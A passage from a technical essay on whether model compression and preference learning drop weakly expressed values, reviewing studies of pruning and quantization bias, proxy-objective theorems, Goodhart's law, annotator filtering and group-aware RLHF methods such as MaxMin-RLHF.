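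$$\text{importance}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

and the algorithm removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives signals of size 1, and a weight of 0.2 receives signals of size 10. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first. Wanda scores them 0.5 and 2, so it removes the first.

The square of this score is the squared error that removing the weight adds to the layer's output on the sample text. Wanda removes the weights that contribute least, so it works somewhat like reverse water-filling. A signal present in 1% of the text has a tenth of the L2 norm of an equally strong signal that is always present, so Wanda removes its weights sooner. The choice of sample also matters, because Rath and Maliakkal used 128 passages of ordinary web text, and a weight that matters mainly when someone asks for moral advice might score close to zero on those.

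Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them. The simplest 4-bit method takes the largest absolute value in a group of weights and divides it by 7 to get the step size. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and any weight between -0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero. A single outlier of 7 would raise the step to 1 and turn every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 into zero.

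All three methods contain a threshold, but it applies to single numbers inside the network, and a human value may depend on thousands of them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) show in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* that rounding can delete weak signals or just add noise. They quantized activations, the signals that pass between layers, instead of weights. At the layer inputs with the largest outliers, 4-bit rounding turned 93% to 98% of the numbers into zeros, which deleted 19% to 31% of the signal's energy. Developers now commonly rotate the activations first, which spreads the outliers across all coordinates. After a full rotation, rounding to zero deleted only 0.5% of the energy, and the remaining error was much more like random noise.

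When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the signals at one point in a network to 3 bits without rotating them first, the models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a repeated pattern. When they instead added random noise of the same size as the rounding error, the models kept 68%. So with the same number of bits, rotating the signals can determine whether quantization drops the weak ones or adds a small error to all of them.

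Some newer quantizers deliberately use reverse water-filling. *SPECTRA* (2026) compresses the cache where a language model stores its record of the text so far, and gives no bits to the directions with the least variance. At an average of one bit per coordinate, it kept about 768 of 1,024 directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. GPTQ has no such cutoff because it allocates bits equally, and according to *WaterSIC* (2026), this can leave it arbitrarily far from the theoretical optimum. Most of the studies below used methods without a cutoff, so if those methods remove weak components first, they must do so for another reason.

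### Which images a pruned network gets wrong

Work on this question began with image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They tested whether each class's accuracy changed as much as overall accuracy, as it should if pruning affects all classes equally. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common prediction among the pruned networks than among the unpruned ones.

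| | Overall accuracy | Classes out of step | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some of these changes are noise. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would appear to differ from the overall change by chance. The 16-bit networks were almost as accurate as the originals, yet their usual prediction changed on 2,019 images, so the first 2,000 or so in each row are probably noise. The figures for heavy pruning are far above these levels, so heavy pruning clearly does not degrade performance uniformly.

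Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning. However, they mainly compare 8-bit quantization with 90% pruning, which lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points more. When both methods left overall accuracy at 76.46%, quantization changed accuracy out of proportion to the overall change in 119 classes, compared with 68 for pruning.

The images whose classification changed after pruning were mostly hard ones. An unpruned network classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Eighty-five people described a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. They judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, again compared with 9%. These results show that pruning affects ambiguous cases most, but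 they provide little evidence about rare ones because ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied rarity directly in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* by training networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors were unevenly distributed.

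| | Wrongly called blond | Blond but missed |
|---|---|---|
| Men, unpruned | 0.93% | 63% |
| Men, 95% of weights removed | 1.39% | 68% |
| Women, unpruned | 4.12% | 19% |
| Women, 95% of weights removed | 4.38% | 27% |

The best-known result is in the first column, where the rate of wrongly labelling people blond rose by half for men and by only 6% for women. But a network that had dropped blond men would call fewer men blond, so that rate would have fallen for men. The second column is a better test because it shows the share of blond people that the network recognized. That share fell from 37% to 32% for men (a loss of about 14%) and from 81% to 73% for women (about 10%). Blond men lost more, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small given that they were 16 times rarer. The network also missed 63% of blond men before any pruning, so most of the damage to them was already there.

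Rare classes are often difficult as well, and Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tried to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. She fitted a regression to the accuracy of each class in 120,906 pruned networks, holding constant the accuracy before pruning, the share of weights removed, the dataset and the method. Smaller classes and more complex classes both had lower accuracy after pruning. But she measured complexity by the entropy of an image's pixel values, which doesn't capture how closely a class resembles other classes, so some of the effect of size may still come from difficulty.

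Paganini also pruned a network that read handwritten digits until only 1.4% of its weights remained. Average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%, and the drop was similar for three groups of writers. But accuracy for one writer fell from 100% to 48%, and writers with more tilted digits generally lost more, which an evaluation by group would not have shown.

Later work found that much of the damage is avoidable. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to recognize all 40 attributes in CelebA at once. They could remove 90% to 95% of the weights with no loss of accuracy and no significant increase in bias. They credit longer training and choosing which weights to remove by ranking them across the whole network instead of layer by layer. If that's right, some of the losses in the 2020 experiment came from the procedure rather than the smaller capacity.

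Bias did increase when more than 95% of the weights were removed. Unpruned networks reported the rarer value of each attribute 90% as often as it occurred, and networks with 99.5% of their weights removed reported it 81% as often. An optimal code for a yes/no view also reports the rarer value too seldom. But when Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff at which the network reports each attribute, the bias almost disappeared at up to 90% pruning. Those networks still had the information they needed, so they had not dropped the rarer value.

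### Gradients and curvature

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out which groups should suffer most. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\bar\theta$ the weights after pruning, and $R(a)$ the increase in the average loss for group $a$. They prove that

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\| + \frac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2 + \text{higher-order terms}$$

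The gradient $g_a$ measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. The Hessian $H_a$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda(H_a)$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The bound also rises with the distance between the old weights and the new ones.

Small groups tend to have large gradients at the end of training. The gradient of the overall loss is then zero, so the groups' gradients, weighted by their shares of the data, cancel out. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be nine times as long as the larger group's. The weights end up near the larger group's optimum, where the smaller group's loss is still steep.

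The curvature depends partly on how certain the network is. For a yes/no prediction with probability $f$, one part of Tran and colleagues' bound on the curvature contains the factor $f(1-f)$. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Another part of the bound grows with the network's errors. Groups with uncertain or wrong predictions are therefore the most exposed.

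In the paper's main experiment, a network classified faces from the UTKFace dataset by ethnicity. The largest group made up 42% of the images, and its accuracy stayed the same or rose as pruning increased. The smallest group made up 7%, and its accuracy started lower and fell sharply. But in a test with a smaller network and groups based on age, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 18 percentage points at 30% pruning to 13 at 90%.

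The gradient term can raise or lower a group's loss. Because the weighted gradients cancel, a change in the weights that raises the small group's loss lowers the large group's, and vice versa. To a first approximation, pruning should make small groups' results more volatile, but not always worse. The curvature term, however, usually adds loss whichever way the weights move. The approximation behind the bound is most reliable for small changes, and removing 90% of the weights is a large one.

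Tran and colleagues' account and reverse water-filling both predict that small groups do badly, but they differ on curvature. If the loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, an optimal code gives that direction an extra bit, so that both add the same amount to the loss. Magnitude pruning ignores the loss, so the same change does four times as much damage in the sharply curved direction. High curvature therefore protects a direction under reverse water-filling but makes it more vulnerable in Tran and colleagues' account. Their bound also has no water level, so a group's losses can grow gradually without reaching a point where the group disappears.

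The two accounts differ again on values that are rare but firmly learned. Suppose a norm applies in one conversation in a thousand, and the model follows it with near-total certainty. Dropping it would add so little to the average loss that an optimal compressor short of bits would do so early. In Tran and colleagues' account, the norm should be fairly safe, because the model makes few errors on it and is confident in its answers. A common question on which the model is split 51 to 49 would be safe under reverse water-filling but fragile under pruning. Recent experiments with language models give some evidence on both points.

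### Rare facts

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) lists earlier reports that compression does more damage to rare examples, to tasks that require knowledge, and to languages with little training text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this with 2,000 factual questions and four language models. They measured how common an answer was by how many of the other three models knew it. With the best 4-bit setting, each model lost 43% to 51% of the answers that no other model knew. Three models lost only 6% to 9% of the answers that all the others knew, and the fourth lost 19%.

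Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured each model's confidence before quantization to test whether rare answers were lost because the models were less sure of them. Each additional model that knew an answer roughly halved the odds of losing it, and once they accounted for this, confidence made almost no difference. This favors rarity over uncertainty as the explanation.

However, random noise in the activations removed the same kind of fact, and in one model it removed more than twice as many as real quantization did. Noise doesn't allocate bits, so the loss of rare facts does not show that the quantizer applied a threshold to them. Rare facts may have weaker support in the network, so any disturbance removes them first.

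In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA questions, grouped by the popularity of their subjects. The models remained most accurate on facts about popular subjects, but they also lost the largest share of their accuracy on those facts. The differences between groups were small under 4-bit quantization. When pruning removed a fixed number of weights from each small block, the share of accuracy the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for rare facts than for all facts together.

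Guessing could explain part of this. Suppose a model answers 12% of the questions about obscure people correctly, half of them by guessing, for example by inferring a nationality from a surname. If pruning erased every stored fact but left the ability to guess, the model would keep half of its accuracy on these questions. If it had answered 46% of the questions about famous people correctly, including the same 6% by guessing, it would keep only 13% of that accuracy. The two studies also define rarity differently. The answer to a question about an obscure person can be easy to infer, and then most models will get it right. On a second set of questions, Wu and colleagues found a less consistent order of losses.

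*ACE-Compression* (2026) supports the more common view. Compressed models kept more of their broad academic knowledge than of their detailed knowledge about particular people and characters. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning.

### A flipped answer is not a dropped value

Stereotypes are closer to values than factual knowledge is. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with five quantized versions of each on 13 tests of social bias. On one test, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Answers that were uncertain before quantization were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When Hua and colleagues made a model less certain before quantizing it, more answers changed.

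This fits what Tran and colleagues say about uncertainty. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, a rounding error that shifts each by two points reverses its answer, even though the probabilities have barely changed. Some answers become biased this way and about as many become unbiased, so the average stays about the same. If quantization had removed a norm against stereotyping, most changes would be toward more bias, but Hua and colleagues found that significant changes in the bias scores were about equally likely to go either way.

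Across five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the frequency of significant changes showed no clear pattern with model size. If a shortage of capacity caused the changes, the larger models should have had fewer.

An average can still hide a real change for one group. On questions involving height and sex, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men when averaged over all models, but the changes reached −14.1% and +18.6% in individual models. Wu and colleagues found a similar cancellation with one 3-bit method, where stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women. These are extreme cases from many comparisons, and some extremes would occur by chance.

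The changes from pruning did go mostly in one direction. Rath and Maliakkal used 12,148 questions from the social bias test BBQ that don't contain enough information to answer. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something, and the right response is that nobody can tell. The other options are the two people, one of whom fits the stereotype, so random guessing would pick the stereotype a third of the time. The table shows the results for Wanda, including perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

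| | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 70% removed | Rise in perplexity at 50% | Rise at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 47% | 657% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 28% | 337% |

Mistral with 50% of its weights removed is the clearest example of selective loss. It predicted text almost as well as before, but it chose the stereotype more than half the time, which is more often than it would have by guessing. Magnitude pruning at the same level raised Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers less, to about 41%, and damaged its text prediction more. When Rath and Maliakkal removed half the weights at random, all three models chose the stereotype about a third of the time and could no longer predict text at all.

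They call this a paradox, because the method that best preserves fluent text did the most harm to Mistral's caution. They argue that the habit of admitting uncertainty depends on a small set of weights that carry little signal in ordinary web text, so Wanda removes them early. If so, Wanda drops a weakly expressed norm. They did not test this explanation, for example by including ambiguous questions in the sample text that Wanda uses.

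The order was reversed in the other two models, Gemma and Phi. At 50% pruning, they had become much worse at predicting text but gave no more stereotyped answers than before. At 70%, Gemma chose the stereotyped answer, the other person and "unknown" about a third of the time each, as it would if it were guessing. It had lost the norm, but it had apparently also lost the ability to answer the questions.

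Rath and Maliakkal also report that, at 70% pruning, 48% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew one in at least one of five attempts. Independent random guesses would do the same for 87% of questions, so this figure doesn't distinguish new prejudice from confusion either.

Other studies found less bias after compression. Wu and colleagues also used BBQ, but with a different scoring method. Their overall bias scores changed by anywhere from a 5-point decrease to a 4-point increase, and most fell. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that toxicity fell in every model tested. The quantized models also gave fewer useful responses and more often failed to answer, so they may have become less toxic partly because they were less capable.

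### From classes and stereotypes to values

How common a value is in training data is harder to measure than how common a class of images is, because images can be counted by label, while a value usually affects answers to prompts that also involve other values. Nobody in these studies measured how strongly the training data had expressed the behavior that pruning removed. The norm of admitting uncertainty may be weak compared with the associations in web text, or it may be strong but stored in a fragile way. None of the studies compressed a reward model, where a researcher could compare the score gaps for a common and a rare preference before and after compression.

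*UniComp* (2026) comes closest to testing values themselves. It measured how compression affects moral judgment, using SC101 (everyday social norms), ETHICS (moral questions) and MoralChoice (choices between two actions). These are some of its scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | SC101 | ETHICS | MoralChoice, clear cases | MoralChoice, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
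| 4-bit, AWQ | 61.1 | 65.9 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 59.5 | 65.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 66.8 | 69.7 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights removed | 64.0 | 54.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 |

The 4-bit methods barely changed the scores. Pruning lowered the MoralChoice scores but slightly raised the scores for everyday norms. Both versions of Wanda removed half the weights, yet one raised the ETHICS score by 3.6 points and the other lowered it by 11.6. Since both removed the same number of weights, the difference came from which weights each version could remove.

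The scores also can't show whether the model lost its less common moral views, because each test compares the model's answers with a single standard. If pruning removed a minority's view and left only the majority's, the score could stay the same or rise.

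## Why does it matter whether a value is missing or only blurred?

A learner that keeps a tenth of a value can have almost the same average error as one that keeps none of it. The difference matters once a system optimizes what it has learned.

Suppose a system divides ten units of effort between two goods, $a$ and $b$, and people's true utility is $\ln a + \ln b$. Each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either good approaches zero. The system maximizes a proxy, $\ln a + w\ln b$, where $w$ is the weight it has learned for $b$. At the proxy's best split, moving a little effort between the goods doesn't raise the proxy, so $1/a = w/b$, and $b$ gets $w$ times as much effort as $a$.

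| Learned weight on $b$ | Split ($a$, $b$) | True utility | Squared error in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.67, 3.33 | 3.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.09, 0.91 | 2.11 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 9.90, 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 10, 0 | falls without limit | 1 |

Halving the weight on a value adds 0.25 to the squared error and lowers people's utility by 0.12. Cutting the weight from a tenth of its original size to zero adds only 0.19 to the squared error, but the loss in utility has no limit. A compressor that minimizes squared error would therefore gain little from keeping the last tenth.

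Shrinking both weights by the same factor would do no harm here. If the learner halved them, the proxy would have the same best split as the true utility, and people would still get 3.22.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

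The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would give it a higher score, so it would not have stopped there.

This argument holds only if every attribute uses resources that could instead raise the proxy score. In the film reviews, brevity meets that condition only if longer reviews score higher for positivity.

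An attribute can also reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough and the set of possible states above any given level of utility is compact. Compactness loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough for this if the utility that each attribute adds per unit of resources falls toward zero as the attribute grows.

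Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, optimizing it eventually left overall utility lower than at the start. When the proxy included ad revenue and engagement quality, utility rose before it fell, so a developer who tested the system early would have seen an improvement.

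A compressor can drop a value component without omitting an attribute in this sense. As in the film site example, a code that drops a difference between people assigns everyone the average preference, which blurs the value but doesn't remove it. If one person in ten values $b$ as much as $a$ and the rest don't care about $b$, the average weight on $b$ is 0.1, and a system that uses it for everyone leaves the minority with a utility of 2.11. But if a reward model's internal vector no longer shows which responses contain more of $b$, the value is removed, because the score can't depend on $b$ and the weight on $b$ is zero for everyone.

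### "Value is Fragile"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this argument informally in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so spends eternity replaying one highly optimized experience. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or loves anyone real. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone could ruin the future, though he doesn't think this is true of every value.

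Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples set a component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She writes that human faces would be "fragile" by the same reasoning, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace expects values learned from data to have similarly small, harmless errors.

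The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether trained models leave things out. A weakly expressed value is more like a hearing aid than a nose, because nearly every face in the training data has a nose and few have a hearing aid. A generator that never drew hearing aids would still produce convincing faces, and few people would notice the omission.

Grace also points out that people's values differ, so human values form a region rather than a single point. A future determined by an AI with values in that region might be no worse for you than one determined by another person's values. This is little comfort to a minority, since an AI that kept only the majority's values would also be in the region.

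The online post *On the fragility of values* makes a similar distinction. It argues that a system maximizing the sum of the true utility and some unrelated goal would still produce a good world. On this view, values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition includes them all. A reply notes that the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximize it, so an omitted value might survive as a by-product.

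### If utility is bounded

The catastrophic loss in the two-good example depends on utility being logarithmic. If utility were $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ instead, the best split would yield 4.47 and a proxy that omitted $b$ would yield 3.16, a loss of 29%. A proxy that gave $b$ a tenth of its true weight would yield 3.46, so a missing value would be only slightly worse than a badly blurred one. The square root suits things people can do without. For the low-income students who needed to know about the Pell Grant, the information was probably closer to a necessity, which the logarithm suits better.

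A bound on utility limits how much each person can lose, but it doesn't protect a minority. If 1% of people lose everything and the rest lose nothing, average utility falls by about 1%.

Bounded utility can also leave room for a very large loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that the true reward of any outcome is between −1 and 1. They then calculate how many bits a proxy $\hat r$ must carry about the true reward $r^*$ to be safe for a highly capable agent to maximize:

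$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and $\epsilon$ is slightly more than an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary goal. $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a yes/no event with probability $x$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The number $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and a million comparisons can't carry that much.

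The bound probably overstates the problem for human values. The proof assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another, or that this is true between groups of similar outcomes. But someone who objects to one lie will usually object to others, so a few general values can cover a vast number of outcomes.

### If optimization is mild

Suppose effort starts out equally divided between $a$ and $b$, and the system may move only one unit. Even a proxy that omits $b$ then produces a split of 6 and 4, with a utility of 3.18, compared with 3.22 for the equal split. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, Goldilocks' Law, which states that however few bits a proxy carries, some proxy of that size beats acting without information if the agent optimizes it by the right amount.

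*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the right amount is easy to calculate. A model produces each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a rare third answer 2% of the time. The three answers have true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious score that favors the rare answer, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

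Average acceptability is 0.74 before optimization. It rises to 0.86 under the formula for the optimal RLHF policy when the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.04, because the model produces the best answer more often. As the penalty weakens further, average acceptability falls to 0.78 at $\beta = 0.01$ and to 0.40 at $\beta = 0.002$, where the model almost always gives the rare answer.

Staying near the starting behavior protects a minority only if that behavior already serves it. If the split between $a$ and $b$ starts at 9.5 and 0.5, a system that may move one unit can remove $b$'s entire share. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models rarely give traditional answers, so a penalty for drifting from such models would mostly keep those answers rare. A weak penalty would be no better where opinions conflict, because RLHF then pushes the model further toward the majority's preference.

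### If the missing value comes along with others

A system still promotes an omitted value if whatever it maximizes also tends to produce that value. But a correlation in ordinary data can disappear under optimization, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization by looking only at cases where the proxy, the quantity being maximized, exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. In the worst case, the true goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

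According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy becomes first useless and then harmful as extremely large gaps between the proxy and the goal become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. The three-answer example is similar because reward and acceptability are positively correlated across the model's ordinary output but diverge on the rare answer.

Minorities can rely on correlations less than other people can, especially if they hold an unusual combination of values. If a minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants, the correlation is negative, and optimizing for the majority works against the minority.

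### If people can correct the system later

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the proxy can prevent the harm. At each update, the person includes the attributes where a unit of resources would add the most utility. This guarantees improvement as long as a unit would add strictly more utility there than in the omitted attributes, and the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might destroy resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

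The two-good example shows why feedback could work. When $b$ has fallen to 0.1, a little more $b$ is worth about a hundred times as much as the same amount of $a$, so people have a strong reason to complain.

However, the model includes only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Suppose 10% of annotators care about $b$ and always choose the response that contains more of it, while everyone else chooses at random. That response wins 55% of the time, a score gap of 0.2. The gap can't grow however much the minority comes to want $b$, because its members already choose that response every time. Ordinary comparisons would therefore correct the loss of a universal value, such as a dislike of repetition, much more reliably than the loss of a minority's value. Feedback would help a minority more if it also recorded who was objecting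 or how much they had lost.

### When a weak signal is an error

Some weak components of preference data are mistakes, and a model improves by dropping them. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained models to predict how different demographic groups rate the politeness of a text. Models trained on majority labels matched the groups' actual ratings better than models trained on every annotator's labels, apparently because voting removed careless answers. For offensiveness, the differences between methods were not significant.

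Keeping errors can be harmful too. In the three-answer example, the reward included everything that made an answer acceptable, and the spurious score alone caused the harm.

A learner can't determine from signal strength alone which weak components to keep. Suppose 90% of the labels on a set of comparisons favor response A. This could be because everyone prefers A but one click in ten is a mistake, or because one person in ten sincerely prefers B. Both cases produce the same pooled labels, score gap (2.2), and signal strength. Any rule based only on strength, including reverse water-filling, must therefore treat mistakes and sincere dissent alike.

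Asking the same people twice would distinguish random slips from sincere dissent. If the dissent is random, 1% of people will choose B both times, compared with 10% if it is sincere. But consistent answers don't prove sincerity, since an annotator may be fooled by a confident tone every time or click the same answer throughout.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters that score annotators by their pattern of answers. They used safety ratings by 123 people and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. Earlier quality checks had identified 15% of the raters and 19% of the crowdworkers as spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so they were less random than sincere annotators. Instead of spammers, the filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority. Removing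 more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label further from the genuine participants' average.

Information about annotators' groups can help recover a minority's views. NUTMEG, a method from Ivey and colleagues, estimates how careless each annotator is and what each group thinks. In simulations with an 80/20 split and five labels per item, older methods did worse on the minority's views as the groups disagreed more often, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. But each annotator's group has to be known or inferred, and small groups need many more labels. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the annotators, but a group with 10% would need more than 15.

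Developers who can't tell errors from values can treat the same disagreement in opposite ways. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, counts mistaken labels among minority preferences and tries to correct for the "negative influence" of both. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular cultures and keeps only the minority's comparisons that contradict a general reward model, between a third and a half of the data.

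Keeping only the contradictions also concentrates errors. Suppose a minority truly differs from the majority on 30% of comparisons, 5% of its labels are mistakes, and the general model always predicts the majority's choice. The filter then keeps 32% of the comparisons, and about 11% of those have mistaken labels.

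## How can weak values be kept without more capacity?

Adding capacity lowers the water level, so an optimal code drops fewer value components. Without more capacity, a developer can strengthen the signal of weak values, change what counts as an error, or reserve some capacity for weak values. Each option gives weak values bits that would otherwise encode something else.

### Counting some errors more than others

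A learner can keep a weak value without more capacity if errors on that value count for more in the loss. The film site had 4 bits per reader to encode four preferences, with variances of 8, 4, 1 and 0.25. The optimal code dropped the preference for spoiler warnings because its variance, 0.25, was below the water level of 0.5. If errors on that preference get a weight above 2 and the others keep a weight of 1, the optimal code gives it some of the same 4 bits.

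| Weight on spoiler warnings | Sentiment retained | Formality retained | Humor retained | Spoiler warnings retained | Total unweighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 87.5% | 50% | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 93% | 85% | 41% | 41% | 1.93 |
| 16 | 89% | 79% | 16% | 79% | 2.58 |
| 32 | 87.5% | 75% | 0 | 87.5% | 3.03 |

At a weight of 4, each of the other three preferences loses an eighth of a bit, and its squared error rises by 0.09. That is about 1% of the variance in sentiment but 9% of the variance in humor, so humor, the next-weakest preference, loses the most accuracy relative to its variance. At a weight of 32, the code drops humor instead of spoiler warnings.

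Reweighting sacrifices more accuracy on other values when capacity is scarce. When Anthropic's researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, the smallest reward model lost about five times as much accuracy on helpfulness as the largest.

The developer also has to know which errors to weight more heavily. That is feasible for a value tied to a recognizable kind of prompt. It is much harder for a value held by a hidden minority, because giving more weight to every comparison that contradicts the majority would also amplify careless clicks.

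### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF in effect chooses the weights by a rule, but it first has to find the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators' choices and repeats both steps. With 60 simulated annotators, split evenly between two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

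The language model's training then follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the lowest average. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B. In the 10:1 mixture, the second group of each pair is the minority.

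| | MaxMin | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin's reward models were trained on an even mixture of annotators, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. There, MaxMin gains 8, 2 and 3 percentage points for the second group and less than 2 points for the first. Against the 10:1 models, it gains 10 to 15 points for the second group. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so one changed verdict moves it by two points. MaxMin scores higher in all six 1:1 comparisons, but most of the differences are about that size.

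The gains in this experiment left no group visibly worse off. In general, though, the better-off group would probably lose some reward, since the algorithm ignores its reward as long as another group's is lower. The method also needs extra capacity, because it uses a whole reward model for each group.

It is hard to decide which group is worst off because the groups' scores aren't on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the predicted choices stay the same, but it could keep that group from ever counting as the worst off. Someone has to choose a common scale, because the recorded choices can't determine it.

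### Sharing what the groups have in common

MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities because it estimates each group's reward model from that group's data alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes a single network with a shared layer. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the vector of features for response $y$ to prompt $x$, group $u$ gives it the score

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$ has $K$ columns, one for each trait people might care about, and every annotator's choices help train it. Only the short list of weights $w_u$ is specific to the group.

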